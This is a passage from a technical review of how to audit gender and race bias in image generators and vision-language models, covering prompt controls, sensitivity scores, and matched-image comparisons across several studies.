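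Simple alterations such as blur and hue shifts were a good choice because the researchers could apply them at a known strength, whereas a generative editor might have introduced its own biases or changed several features at once. The researchers also checked that people could still recognise gender, and people's answers on strongly altered images matched the original labels at least 99.5% of the time. The slight loss came from black patches that sometimes covered part of a face. This check rules out the simplest explanation for the changes, that the alterations made gender unrecognisable, but a model may find a face beside a black patch harder to read than a person does. Asking each model the person's gender before and after the alteration would test that directly.

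A score can depend on the setting and still reflect a real response to gender. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, edited only the faces in photographs and found that models' judgements still differed between groups. Hirota and colleagues' experiment shows that such benchmarks measure a mixture of gender bias and responses to spurious features, so their conclusion that the benchmarks measure responses to spurious features "rather than" gender bias is overstated.

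### Reporting sensitivity beside the score

Hirota and colleagues doubt that a dataset can be free of these correlations, because many features have no labels and removing every correlated feature would also remove useful information. They recommend publishing every bias score with a measure of how sensitive it is to such features, which would warn readers about fragile results.

Their example for using the two numbers is less convincing. They would consider a model with a YGap of 0.05 and an average Δ of 10% "more reliably unbiased" than one with a YGap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. But a 10% change would put the first model's YGap between 0.045 and 0.055, and a 50% change would put the second's between 0.015 and 0.045. The second model's score is less stable, but within those ranges it is never higher than the first's.

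They also suggest a combined score, bias × (1 + αΔ), where α sets how heavily to penalise instability. With Δ written as a fraction and α equal to 1, the models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the second still looks less biased. The order reverses only if α is above 2, and the data don't determine what α should be.

An auditor should report the original score, the altered score and the signed difference between them in the original units. The difference needs a margin of error, which the auditor can get by repeatedly resampling the images and recalculating both scores. Reporting Δ as well is useful when the original score is well away from zero.

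### What 2026 studies have added

Repeating the YGap test on newer models is difficult because many of them decline to judge people. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried a benchmark of this kind in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* and found that GPT-5 refused or answered "Unsure" for 97% of the prompts. With so few usable answers, YGap will usually be tiny and Δ unstable. They instead attached a photograph as the user's own and asked for a story about an imaginary person. In one model, switching from close-up faces to everyday scenes changed the vocabulary of the stories less than it changed descriptions of the photographs. This is partly expected, since the story didn't have to be about the photograph.

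For *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces with Google's Imagen 4 and used another Google model to make about 50 edits of each, changing one feature at a time, such as clothes, glasses or hairstyle. They reviewed 90% of the images by hand, and 98% of those passed. Six vision-language models then chose between pairs of words such as "wealthy" and "poor". The researchers measured the change in how often a model chose the favourable word as a difference rather than a ratio, which avoids dividing by a small score. Clothing style produced the largest shifts, and about 15 attributes accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift.

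Some of the clothing shift could come from the framing, because the original portraits showed only the head and shoulders while the clothing edits showed the whole body. Comparing two full-length portraits in different outfits would avoid this. Kolli and colleagues compared the models' judgments of men and women, but averaged the clothing shifts over both. An outfit that lowers everyone's rating by 10 points leaves the gap between men and women unchanged, so an auditor measuring gender bias would have to compare the shift for men with the shift for women.

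As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full sensitivity test of a generator's bias score.

### Testing generated images

Neither test can measure the effect of clothing without changes. Covering or cutting out the whole person also removes the clothes, and blurring the background leaves them untouched. An auditor can instead run the prediction test with the face, hair and skin hidden but the clothes visible.

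A classifier that sees only clothing is best used on the comparison images in an association test. The white coats of Sora's doctors could cancel the gender signal only if the men and women in the plain comparison images dressed differently. That explanation is plausible if the classifier can tell these men and women apart, and less likely if it can't, though a better classifier might still find a difference. A second classifier that sees only each person's outline would show how much of the signal comes from body shape.

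With generated images, the auditor can take the gender label from the prompt instead of relying on captions. If a man and a woman are generated from the same seed, both images should go in the same set, either training or test, because their layouts may be nearly identical. The test set also has to be large. With 100 images of each gender, chance alone could produce an AUC from about 42% to 58%, so a result like the 58.0% from COCO's average colours would be inconclusive. About 1,600 images of each gender would narrow the range to 48% to 52%.

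A list of features is easier to interpret than a classifier's score. Chakraborty and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each generated image under eight headings, including attire and objects, and told it to call the subject "the person" and not to infer gender. They then asked a yes-or-no question about every feature listed. A separate detector located the objects, and they counted an object as held if its box contained the person's wrist. An auditor could train a simple classifier on such a list. Hiding the face before asking for descriptions would be safer, since a model might call the same garment a shirt on a man and a blouse on a woman.

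Each generator needs its own test, because results can differ widely between them. Chakraborty and colleagues ranked occupations by how differently each of four generators depicted men and women, and the rankings correlated at only 0.04 to 0.45 between generators. Wu and colleagues found that even when prompts didn't mention gender, the objects in the resulting images resembled those in images of men more than those in images of women.

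For the sensitivity test, the auditor should edit existing images rather than generate new ones, because a new prompt could also change the faces or the share of women. With the doctors, the auditor could recolour the coats to match the plain sets, recalculate the score, and then separately recolour the clothes in the comparison sets. Recolouring a background patch of the same size would show how much any edit of that size changes the score. Comparing two new batches from the same prompt would show how much the score varies without any edit.

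As with matched comparison sets, if the altered scores are closer than the original scores to the raters' counts across many jobs, they are probably better measures of who appears. Raters can't count a link such as one between women and pleasantness, so the auditor has no equivalent check and can report only how much the score varies.

### Testing video frames

In a video, every alteration must be consistent from frame to frame. A random hue shift in each frame would make the clip flicker, and a mask that slips as the person turns would expose the face or hide the clothes. The auditor should check the masks in the frames with the most movement, then recalculate the score for the whole clip.

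Frames from one clip are nearly identical, so they all have to go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier can score well on the test by recognising the clip, without learning anything about gender. With 30 test clips of each gender, chance could move an AUC by about 0.15 in either direction, however many frames the auditor takes from each clip.

The Sora videos also show why it matters which feature a test alters. Sun and colleagues asked for plain grey backgrounds, so blurring the background would have changed almost nothing. The score for doctors would have looked stable even though it did not reflect the association with men.

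## Controlling clothing and setting through the prompt

Editing finished images shows how far a score depends on clothes or scenery. An auditor can also try to prevent this dependence by specifying the clothes or setting in the prompt. This needs no editing software, but any word in the prompt can change the person as well as their clothes or surroundings.

| Prompt control | What it holds constant | What it leaves free | Cost in realism |
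|---|---|---|---|
| Face on a plain background | The backdrop and, roughly, the framing | Collars, coats, glasses, hair, expression | High, because few users ask for such images |
| Named clothing | The type of garment, if the generator obeys | Cut, accessories, who appears | Low for ordinary work clothes |
| One fixed scene | The place and activity | Clothes, tools, often the framing | Low if the scene suits the job, but the result covers only that scene |
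| Several scenes | The mix of scenes for each group | Clothes and tools in every scene | Low |
| Many wordings | Nothing in any single image | Everything, though the average depends less on one phrase | Low |

### A face on a grey background

Sun and colleagues used the template "A video of the face of a/an ... on a gray background" for every person in their main experiments. They took "the face of" from earlier work on image generators, where it made the output more uniform, and added the gray background for the same reason.

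Templates like this mainly remove scenery and other people. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the bare prompt "a surgeon" often produced a group, so the study switched to "a portrait of a surgeon" and had to replace very few images. Looser prompts produce far more unusable images. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, used prompts such as "a person and a pillow", and only 71% of its 3.2 million images passed the checks for a person of recognisable gender.

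The grey background doesn't remove clothes. A picture of a face usually includes the neck and shoulders, so it can show a collar, a tie or the top of a white coat, as well as glasses. The word "doctor" is still in the prompt, and the generator has learned what doctors wear. With the corridor and the desk gone, clothes may be the clearest sign of the job left in the picture. Sun and colleagues say that isolating the person lets the embeddings capture "only their demographic characteristics", but their near-zero score for doctors came from videos made with this template.

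They also tried adding the word "working" to the prompts, and the videos became more strongly associated with men, but they give no figures. Sora may have generated more men, or it may have added work clothes and tools that moved the embeddings towards the comparison videos of men. Counting the men in both sets of videos would have distinguished these explanations.

### The check with richer scenes

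Sun and colleagues accept that few people would ask for a face on a grey background, so they made 30 more videos with natural prompts. These covered librarians, postal workers, lawyers, airline pilots and laureates of the Nobel physics and peace prizes, with five prompts for each. One prompt describes a librarian reshelving a book, and another describes a librarian eating lunch. Three annotators labelled the perceived gender and race in every video.

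For the jobs and awards that the original test had linked with European Americans, the annotators' labels matched that link in more than 90% of the videos. Sun and colleagues report that the gender labels were also as expected, with perfect agreement between annotators (kappa = 1).

This is reasonable evidence that the grey background doesn't cause the strongest patterns in who appears, but five videos per job is a very small sample. Even if all five pilots were men, the true share of men could be as low as 48%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval. The check also left out doctors, engineers and software developers, the three jobs for which the embedding test had failed. Because it relied on human labels, it doesn't show whether the embedding scores would be reliable in a cockpit or a library, where much more scenery could affect them.

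### Moving a job to an unrelated place

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested scene control on a much larger scale. It placed each of 92 jobs from the official US list of occupations in three conditions: no context ("a photo of a doctor"), a related place such as a clinic, sometimes with an activity, and an unrelated place such as a supermarket or a park. Each job had 18 prompts, for 1,656 in all. Four generators (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) each made ten images per prompt, for a total of 66,240. GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model, then described each image under 30 headings, including gender, clothing, objects and camera framing.

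Kolli and colleagues use two scores. The first, Bias Intensity, measures how concentrated the labels under one heading are:

Bias Intensity = 1 − entropy of the labels / largest possible entropy

The score uses entropy to measure how unevenly the images are spread over the labels. With two labels, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.53, and a set with only one label scores 1. The score doesn't show whether a pattern is unfair or which label is most common.

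The second, the Context Consistency Score, follows one label for one job across the three conditions:

Context Consistency Score = prevalence in % / (1 + range in percentage points)

The range is the gap between the conditions with the highest and lowest prevalence. Kolli and colleagues calculate the score for each generator and average the four results. These are some of the labels they report:

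| Job and label | Prevalence in SDXL / SD 3.5 / FLUX.1 / Qwen-Image | Largest range in any generator | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer, woman | 100 / 100 / 98 / 100% | 4.0 points | 79.9 |
| Mechanic, man | 99 / 99 / 94 / 100% | 8.0 points | 40.0 |
| Nurse, woman | 99 / 99 / 99 / 99% | 5.0 points | 32.0 |
| Pharmacist, coat | 33 / 33 / 31 / 50% | 4.7 points | 22.3 |
| Baker, apron | 33 / 32 / 31 / 33% | 4.4 points | 12.6 |
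| Welder, gloves | 31 / 32 / 29 / 32% | 2.6 points | 10.7 |
| Doctor, coat | 31 / 35 / 33 / 50% | 12.3 points | 9.0 |

Changing the setting in the prompt doesn't reliably change the clothes. Bakers wore aprons, and welders wore gloves, about as often in scenes that gave them no reason to as in scenes that did. An auditor who moves doctors to a park to get rid of their white coats will probably find that the doctors still wear them.

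The consistency score is hard to use because a small change can lower it sharply. FLUX.1 drew 98% of its dancers as women, but a range of four points cut its score to 19.7, while the other three generators scored 100. It is better to read the prevalence and the range separately. Kolli and colleagues also picked these examples to illustrate persistence, and their longer list includes results that did shift, such as the share of women among FLUX.1's housekeepers. The 12.3-point range for doctors' coats in Stable Diffusion 3.5 was not significant (p = 0.20), but that does not prove that nothing changed.

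### Why garment percentages look low

GPT-5-mini gave each person one gender label, so 99% means that nearly every nurse was labeled a woman. For clothes and objects it wrote a list, and several items could appear in the same image. The gender and clothing percentages in the table are therefore not directly comparable, and they do not show that gender is three times as persistent as a coat.

Kolli and colleagues define prevalence as a share of images, but their published garment figures look more like shares of all the garments listed. The figures for coats on pharmacists and shirts on farmers, bartenders and politicians are all between 30% and 34% in three of the generators, and 49% or 50% in Qwen-Image. Figures for such different jobs are unlikely to match this closely by chance. If every description listed a coat, a shirt and trousers, a coat worn in every image would make up a third of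 the garments listed, or half if every description listed only two garments. The 33% for pharmacists could therefore mean that almost all of them wore coats. The team's released data should settle the question, but until someone checks, the garment figures are better evidence of stability between scenes than of how often a garment appears.

### Why concentration both rose and fell

The paper's main result is that unrelated scenes increased concentration. When Kolli and colleagues pooled the images of all 92 jobs, average Bias Intensity rose from 0.452 with no context to 0.499 in unrelated scenes. When they instead calculated it for each job and then averaged the results, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694, a drop they give as 0.031 before rounding.

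An invented example with two jobs shows how both can happen. With no scene in the prompt, every baker appears in warm colours and every surgeon in cool ones. Each job scores 1 because its images are all alike, but the pooled images split evenly and score 0. If the prompt instead places both jobs in a park, and 90% of the images for each are warm, each job's score falls to 0.53 and the pooled score rises to 0.53.

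Images of different jobs became more alike, and the images within each job became slightly more varied. Scenery had the largest pooled increase (0.093), which makes sense if parks and supermarkets look much the same whoever is in them. For attributes of people, the pooled score rose by 0.042 and the per-job score fell by 0.035. The 0.047 is therefore not evidence that an unrelated scene strengthens the stereotype of any particular job.

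Framing also became more uniform in unrelated scenes (up 0.120 in the pooled score), and depth of field became more varied. Framing matters here because wider shots show more of the clothing.

### Control words that change who appears

Nurses and mechanics hardly changed gender between scenes, but scene words look much less safe to add when no job in the prompt is already tied to one gender. Girrbach and colleagues gave five generators 3,217 prompts that didn't mention gender and measured the proportion of women in the results. School settings produced 68% women, and car-related places 7%. Jewellery and similar adornments produced 77%, and metal objects 21%. Most office settings produced mainly men, so adding "in an office", an obvious way to standardise a professional portrait, can itself change the proportion of women.

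Some of the object effect could come from the labelling, because the model that assigned gender used crops of each person that still included their clothes and jewellery. It labelled 228 of 229 real photographs correctly in a separate check, so the labelling probably explains only a small part of differences this large.

Words about style can have similar effects. For *Beyond the Prompt*, the researchers generated 100 images for each combination of generator, hospital job and type of portrait. These are some of the shares of men:

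| Generator and job | "portrait" | "neutral portrait" | "corporate portrait" | "beautiful portrait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream, hospital director | 72% | 46% | 25% | 15% |
| FLUX.1, surgeon | 17% | 17% | 67% | 5% |
| SDXL, paramedic | 82% | 70% | 72% | 20% |
| Qwen-Image, surgeon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The word "neutral" cut the share of men among HiDream's hospital directors by 26 points, well beyond the margin of error of about 13 points. The paper concludes that "corporate" tends to produce men. It did for FLUX.1's surgeons, but it had the opposite effect for HiDream's directors. An auditor therefore can't take a word's bias from one study and subtract it from the results of another. Every prompt also asked for "high quality, detailed and ultra realistic photography, 4K, HDR", and the paper doesn't test whether that phrase affects gender.

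Every generator drew every nurse as a woman, whatever the type of portrait. Together with the *ContextBias* results, this suggests that control phrases distort gender measurements most in jobs where the generator draws a mixture of men and women, because the gender split in strongly stereotyped jobs can't change much.

Asking only for a face doesn't prevent these effects. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) had a language model add neutral-sounding descriptions to prompts, and used classifiers inside the generator to steer the language model towards descriptions that produced one gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, "A photo of the face of a engineer" produced 100% men when the prompt added that the engineer was concentrating on a design problem, looked serious and wore glasses. Several details changed at once,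 so the glasses may not be responsible. For doctors, the search found descriptions that produced 82% men on average and others that produced 78% women. Plitsis and colleagues were looking for extremes, so ordinary prompts will vary less, but the range shows how much a description can change the gender balance without mentioning gender.

### Naming the clothing

The most direct way to control clothing is to name the garment in the prompt, but this leaves some details uncontrolled. "Wearing a white coat" doesn't specify whether the person has a tie or a necklace underneath, and "a sweater" can be loose on one person and fitted on another.

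The choice of garment can also build gender into the control. *GeoBiaset* (2026), a benchmark for systems that guess where a photograph was taken, adds "typical masculine" or "typical feminine" clothing to its prompts and draws the garments from a separate list for each combination of race and gender. The list for Black men includes a suit and tie, and the list for Black women includes wrap dresses and headwraps. The adjectives are meant to clarify ambiguous garments, but an audit built this way couldn't separate a response to gender from a response to dress. To hold clothing constant, the auditor has to describe it in the same words for everyone.

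A short pilot can show whether naming a garment changes the gender balance of the people generated. The auditor generates "a person" and "a person wearing a plain grey sweater", with no job in either prompt, and compares the shares of men. If the shares differ by 20 percentage points, another garment would be a better choice.

### Averaging over wordings

Any phrase may have its own effect, so it is safer to test several. Chakraborty and colleagues list their use of a single template as a limitation of their audit. Girrbach and colleagues wrote each prompt five ways, starting with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". "An individual" produced slightly more men and "a person" slightly more women, but none of the five changed the overall results much.

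*ContextBias* also reports that 93.3% of its combinations of job and label stayed stable when the wording, place or activity changed. However, the average label appeared only about 1% of the time, and a label that rare has little room to vary. Camera labels, which averaged 23.5%, were stable in only 64.9% of cases.

Some ways of naming gender in a prompt are more interchangeable than others. *SCALEX* (2025), a method for exploring what image generators have learned, compared several of them in prompts about jobs. "Man" and "woman", pronouns and relative clauses gave patterns across jobs that correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with those from "male" and "female". First names and titles such as "Ms." agreed less well. The paper suggests that names also convey age and culture, so averaging them with the other forms would mix different comparisons.

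Averaging across wordings also changes the margin of error. Suppose five wordings, with 40 images each, produce 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% men. The mean is 70%. If the auditor treats the 200 images as independent, the margin is 6.4 points, but calculating it from the variation between wordings gives about 10 points. The larger margin is right for a claim about how the generator draws the job in general. Averaging also can't remove an effect that all the wordings share, such as the effect of an office setting when all five place the person in an office.

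### A prompt grid for doctors

To see the effects of clothing and setting separately, the auditor can cross them. For doctors, the basic prompt might be "a waist-up photo of a doctor", with three options for clothing and three for setting. Five wordings and 40 images per wording give 200 images in each of the nine cells, or 1,800 in total. These invented results show the share of men:

| Clothing in the prompt | No setting | "in a hospital corridor" | "in a park" |
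|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 82% | 74% |
| "wearing a white coat" | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| "wearing a plain grey sweater" | 64% | 78% | 60% |

The top-left cell shows who appears when a user types only "a doctor". The other eight show how much that result depends on details the user might add, and an average of all nine would measure neither of these things.

Crossing the two controls matters because their effects may not add up. Here the sweater lowers the share of men by 16 points when the prompt names no setting, but by only 4 in the hospital corridor. An auditor who tested the sweater only in the corridor would have concluded that clothing hardly mattered. This 12-point difference has a margin of error of almost 12 points, before allowing for differences between wordings, so a real audit would need more images to be sure of it.

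The same grid works for an embedding test. The auditor adds "male" and "female" to each cell's prompt and uses the resulting images as that cell's comparison sets. The test then compares doctors in sweaters with male and female doctors in sweaters. If the score changes a lot from row to row while the count of men stays the same, clothing is still affecting the test.

### Checking that the generator obeyed

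Controlling clothing and setting through the prompt works only if the generator follows the prompt. To check this, Girrbach and colleagues used an automatic score, the probability that a vision-language model outputs "yes" to the question of whether the image matches the prompt. This is a useful first filter, but if the prompt describes a doctor in a sweater in a park, a single score can stay high even when the sweater is missing. It is better to ask separately what the person is wearing on their upper body, where they are, and how much of them is visible.

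The people or models answering questions about the images shouldn't see the prompt. When Kolli and colleagues named a garment in the prompt, GPT-5-mini found it in 85% to 88% of the images, depending on the generator. The rest could be the generator's mistakes or GPT-5-mini's, so a person should look at a sample of the apparent failures. GPT-5-mini found the requested framing less often, in 58% to 68% of images, so "waist-up" in the grid needs checking too.

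Deleting images that don't show the clothing specified in the prompt can create a new bias. Suppose a cell has 120 men and 80 women, and 70% of the men and 95% of the women are wearing the specified sweater. Keeping only the people in sweaters leaves 84 men and 76 women, so the share of men falls from 60% to 52.5%. The auditor should report the share before and after deletion, along with the percentage of each perceived gender shown in the specified clothing. If those percentages differ widely, the generator is less likely to depict one group in that clothing, and this is also a finding about bias.

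For video, the auditor should check frames from the beginning, middle and end of the clip. A coat may not come into view until the camera pulls back, and a doctor who starts in a park may end up indoors.

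## Comparing matched images in which only gender or race is changed

Naming clothes or a setting in the prompt can change the gender or race of the people who appear. An auditor can instead name the gender or race and compare pairs of images meant to match in every other way. Matching can overturn the conclusion of an unmatched comparison, but neither of the usual methods of making pairs keeps everything else the same.

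### Changing a word or editing an image

One way to make a pair is to fix the seed and change one word in the prompt, such as "man" to "woman" in "a man working as a doctor". Comparing the two images then measures the total effect of that change, including its effect on clothes and setting.

Fixing the seed doesn't keep the rest of the picture the same when the prompt changes. Wu and colleagues compared same-seed images using a structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images. Images of a "person" scored 0.52 to 0.54 against images of a "woman" and 0.54 to 0.57 against images of a "man". The layout changes because the prompt guides the generator from the first step. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the difference in layout between images of a man and images of a woman reached 80% of its final size after 11% to 25% of the steps, depending on the generator.

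Using one gender's prompt for the early generation steps and the other's for the rest keeps more of the layout, but the image may not show the second gender. When Chakraborty and colleagues tried this, the final images kept 57% to 81% of the original layout. In three of the four generators, the second gender appeared in only 50% to 81% of the images.

Prompt changes unrelated to gender can also rearrange a picture, so a single pair is weak evidence that gender caused a difference. Averaging over pairs generated from many seeds tends to cancel the random changes and leave the systematic differences.

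The alternative is to generate an image of a man and have an editing model change him into a woman. If the edit works, the coat, tools and corridor stay the same. Edited pairs are useful for testing how a classifier or rater responds to the person, but they can't show how the generator depicts women. Chakraborty and colleagues measured how differently men and women were posed and equipped. The effect size was 0.42 to 0.83 for pairs generated from the same seed, but only 0.01 to 0.02 for pairs made by editing the man into a woman.

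### What an edit changes without being asked

Editing models can also change the person in ways the auditor didn't request. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three editing models 84 portraits, 12 from each of seven racial categories. Each model applied 20 instructions to every portrait, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner, which produced 5,040 edited images in total. No instruction mentioned race or skin tone.

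Two vision-language models classified the skin as lighter after editing in 62% to 71% of the images, depending on the editor. The figure was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, but 44% for portraits of white people. The apparent race changed in 14% of the edited portraits of Indian people and 1% of those of white people.

Human raters saw the same pattern but a smaller change. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change in skin tone, the editors averaged 3.46 to 3.64 when models scored them and 3.18 to 3.22 when people did. Twelve portraits per category are also too few to estimate group rates precisely. But even a modest change in skin tone could spoil a matched comparison. If an editor lightens a Black man's skin while putting him in a suit, any change in his rating could come from the suit, the lighter skin or both.

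More detailed instructions can reduce unwanted changes in a person's race. Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin, hair and facial features to the instructions for one editor, which lowered the average race-change score by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people and by 0.06 for white people. An auditor should still compare skin tone, age and hair before and after the edit, separately for each group.

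### How matched faces changed a conclusion

In 2017, researchers tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from African and Scandinavian countries. The classifiers made many more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers of their own and found the same pattern. They also noticed that hair length varied with skin colour in these portraits, and almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair.

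An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a classifier ignores skin colour but mislabels 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women. If 80% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rates are:

- Dark-skinned women: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%
- Light-skinned women: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%

The portraits would suggest a large bias linked to skin colour, although the classifier responds only to hair.

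Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a face generator that turns a list of numbers into a portrait. They had people label 5,000 random faces and worked out how to change the numbers to alter one feature at a time. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so they adjusted the changes to reduce such overlaps. They then made 1,000 grids, each showing one face in all eight combinations of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.

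The generator didn't always produce the faces the researchers intended, so five annotators rated every image in the grids for gender, skin colour, hair length, facial hair, age, make-up, smiling and realism. The 520,000 ratings across both sets of images cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each. If annotators saw a man where the generator was meant to draw a woman, the researchers counted the face as a man's. They removed unrealistic or ambiguous faces, children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000 images.

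| Comparison | Parliamentary portraits | Matched synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More errors on women | More errors on women |
| Dark and light skin | Most errors on dark-skinned women | No consistent difference between people of the same gender and hair length |
| Short and longer hair | Too few light-skinned women with short hair, or men with long hair, to tell | More errors on short-haired women, almost no difference for men |

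Error rates on the synthetic faces were similar to or higher than those on the real portraits, so ease of classification doesn't explain why the skin-colour difference disappeared. Balakrishnan and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up all affected errors, but skin colour had a negligible effect.

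The results on the parliamentary portraits suggest training the classifiers on more dark-skinned women, whereas the results on the matched faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and teenagers.

The images were imperfectly matched, which could affect these conclusions. Lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, which may explain why hair length didn't seem to matter for men. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which the annotators didn't record. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, they would have made fewer errors on dark-skinned women, which could have hidden a real effect of skin colour.

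The regression also controls for make-up and facial hair. Both partly signal gender, so the estimated effect of gender leaves out any effect that operates through them. An auditor who adjusts for suits over-controls in the same way.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested only the two classifiers they had trained, so the study doesn't rule out skin-colour bias in the commercial ones. The original disparity still matters to the people it affects, whatever its cause. If dark-skinned women in some population wear their hair short more often, a classifier that relies on hair will misclassify them more often.

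### Early comparisons of clothes and objects

Researchers compared how generators dress men and women before anyone built matched pairs to measure pose and activity. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argued against guessing the gender of generated people. Instead, they specified gender in prompts such as "a woman riding a bike" and had annotators look for 15 garments and accessories. Dresses and skirts appeared more often with "woman", and suits and slacks more often with "man". Jeans appeared more often with women in DALL-E 2 but more often with men in Stable Diffusion, so researchers need to check even familiar garments in each generator.

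The generator with the smallest average gap, CogView2, also produced the fewest recognisable garments, so a low gap can reflect poor images rather than equal treatment. Naming the garment in the prompt didn't reliably remove the gaps. All three generators failed to put men in dresses, and two struggled to put women in ties.

In *DALL-EVAL*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) used a vision-language model to look for the garments on Zhang and colleagues' list in generated images of men and women in 83 jobs. In Stable Diffusion's images, suits appeared in 35% of those of men and 19% of those of women, and ties appeared in 20% and 0%. With nine images per prompt, the study can compare averages across all the jobs but can't show much about any one job.

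Zhang and colleagues and Cho and colleagues compared overall rates, so they didn't need matched seeds. Wu and colleagues matched seeds and compared every object that a detection program could find. In one set of images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, 69% of the children appeared in images of women, and 91% of the baseball teams appeared in images of men. The three studies showed that a gender word changes much more than the face. But the first two examined garments chosen in advance, and none of the three separated the effect of a job from how the generator depicts men and women in general.

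### An audit without a list of expected differences

Chakraborty and colleagues designed their audit, POSE, to find differences that nobody had thought to list. They used the prompt "A realistic photograph of a man working as ..." and the same prompt with "woman". The 20 occupations ranged from electricians (2.9% women in the US) to hairdressers (92.1%). They made 50 same-seed image pairs per occupation in each of four generators (Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ), and 50 pairs of plain portraits with no occupation named.

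The researchers told Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to describe the images without mentioning gender. They then removed any remaining gendered words, grouped similar phrases and kept the common ones, which left 533 to 599 features for each generator. They fixed this list before comparing men with women so that they couldn't search the descriptions for the largest gaps and test only those.

Testing many features can produce false positives even when the list is fixed. With 560 features and a 5% significance level, about 28 would appear to differ by chance even if the generator depicted men and women identically. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, 51 gaps in posture, activity, framing and objects were specific to an occupation in Stable Diffusion 2.0, compared with 823 in PixArt-Σ.

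The descriptions were only partly blind to gender, because Gemini could still see the person. As a check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same questions about a sample of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The main gaps had the same direction but differed in size. In Gemini's answers, women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to be performing a task, while in Claude's they were 19 points less likely. No human labelled the images, so it is unclear which figure is closer to what viewers would see.

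### Separating the effect of the job

A gap between male and female mechanics could come from the job or from the way the generator always draws men and women. POSE separates these by subtracting the gap in plain portraits:

role-specific gap = gap with the job named − gap with no job named

Suppose an auditor makes 100 pairs of mechanics and 100 pairs of plain portraits, and records who is holding a tool:

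| Prompt | Men holding a tool | Women holding a tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a man/woman working as a mechanic" | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| "a man/woman" | 8% | 3% | 5 points |

The gender-only gap is 5 points, and the other 35 are specific to the role. The margin of error for the role-specific gap has to allow for uncertainty in both the mechanic gap and the portrait gap. Suppose that only the man holds a tool in 45 of the mechanic pairs and only the woman in 5, and that the numbers for the portrait pairs are 7 and 2. The 95% margin of error for the 35-point gap is then about 13 points.

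The subtraction doesn't prove that the word "mechanic" creates a stereotype about mechanics in particular. People in plain portraits rarely hold anything, so the gender-only gap is almost certain to be small. Suppose the auditor also tries "a man/woman fixing a shelf at home" and finds a 25-point gap in tool-holding. Against that baseline, only 15 of the 40 points are specific to mechanics, and the other 25 could appear in any practical task.

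The same problem affects one of POSE's main findings, that gaps in posture appear only once the prompt names a role. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the gaps in performing a task and posing are zero in plain portraits "by construction". The result therefore shows that the gaps arise in pictures of people at work, but not that jobs cause them any more than other activities would.

A large role-specific gap can also mean that the job removed a difference between women and men. For example, the gap in bare shoulders was about 60 percentage points in plain portraits and zero in work clothes. The role-specific gap is therefore 0 − 60 = −60 points, although bare shoulders were equally common among women and men at work. Auditors should report the portrait gap, the work gap and the difference between them, because the difference alone doesn't show what users of the generator will see.

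### What differed between the men and women

On average, in all four generators, women were less often performing a task or looking down at their work than men, and more often idle, posing or framed as in a portrait, while men more often had the tools of the job. PixArt-Σ drew the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations, including some in which most workers are women.

To combine these features, Chakraborty and colleagues scored how closely each image resembled the generator's images of women in the other 19 occupations. They calculated the effect sizes of 0.42 to 0.83 by dividing the difference between the woman's and man's scores by the standard deviation of those differences. The gap tended to be larger in jobs where women made up a smaller share of the workforce. The rank correlation was −0.40 to −0.65 and was statistically significant in three generators.

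The most consistent difference was age. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator. In three generators, the age gap was wider in better-paid jobs.

An automatic classifier estimated these ages. If it underestimates women's ages, perhaps because of make-up, there would be a gap in all the images, including the plain portraits, where Chakraborty and colleagues also found one. That error would not easily explain why the gap grows with pay, unless the women in better-paid jobs wore more make-up. Asking people to estimate the ages in a sample of pairs would help to settle this.

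The generators' rankings of occupations by their gaps in posture, activity and objects correlated only weakly (0.04 to 0.45), but sampling error probably accounts for some of the disagreement. With 50 pairs, the effect size for one occupation has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so many neighbouring occupations could swap places by chance. Splitting one generator's seeds in half and correlating the rankings from each half would show how consistent its ranking is.

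POSE can't show who appears by default, because the prompts in every pair name a gender. Women who appear unrequested may also look different from those generated when the prompt says "woman". An auditor who wants to know both who appears by default and how images change with gender needs a count from neutral prompts as well as the pairs. Chakraborty and colleagues also covered only two genders.

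### Matching images for race

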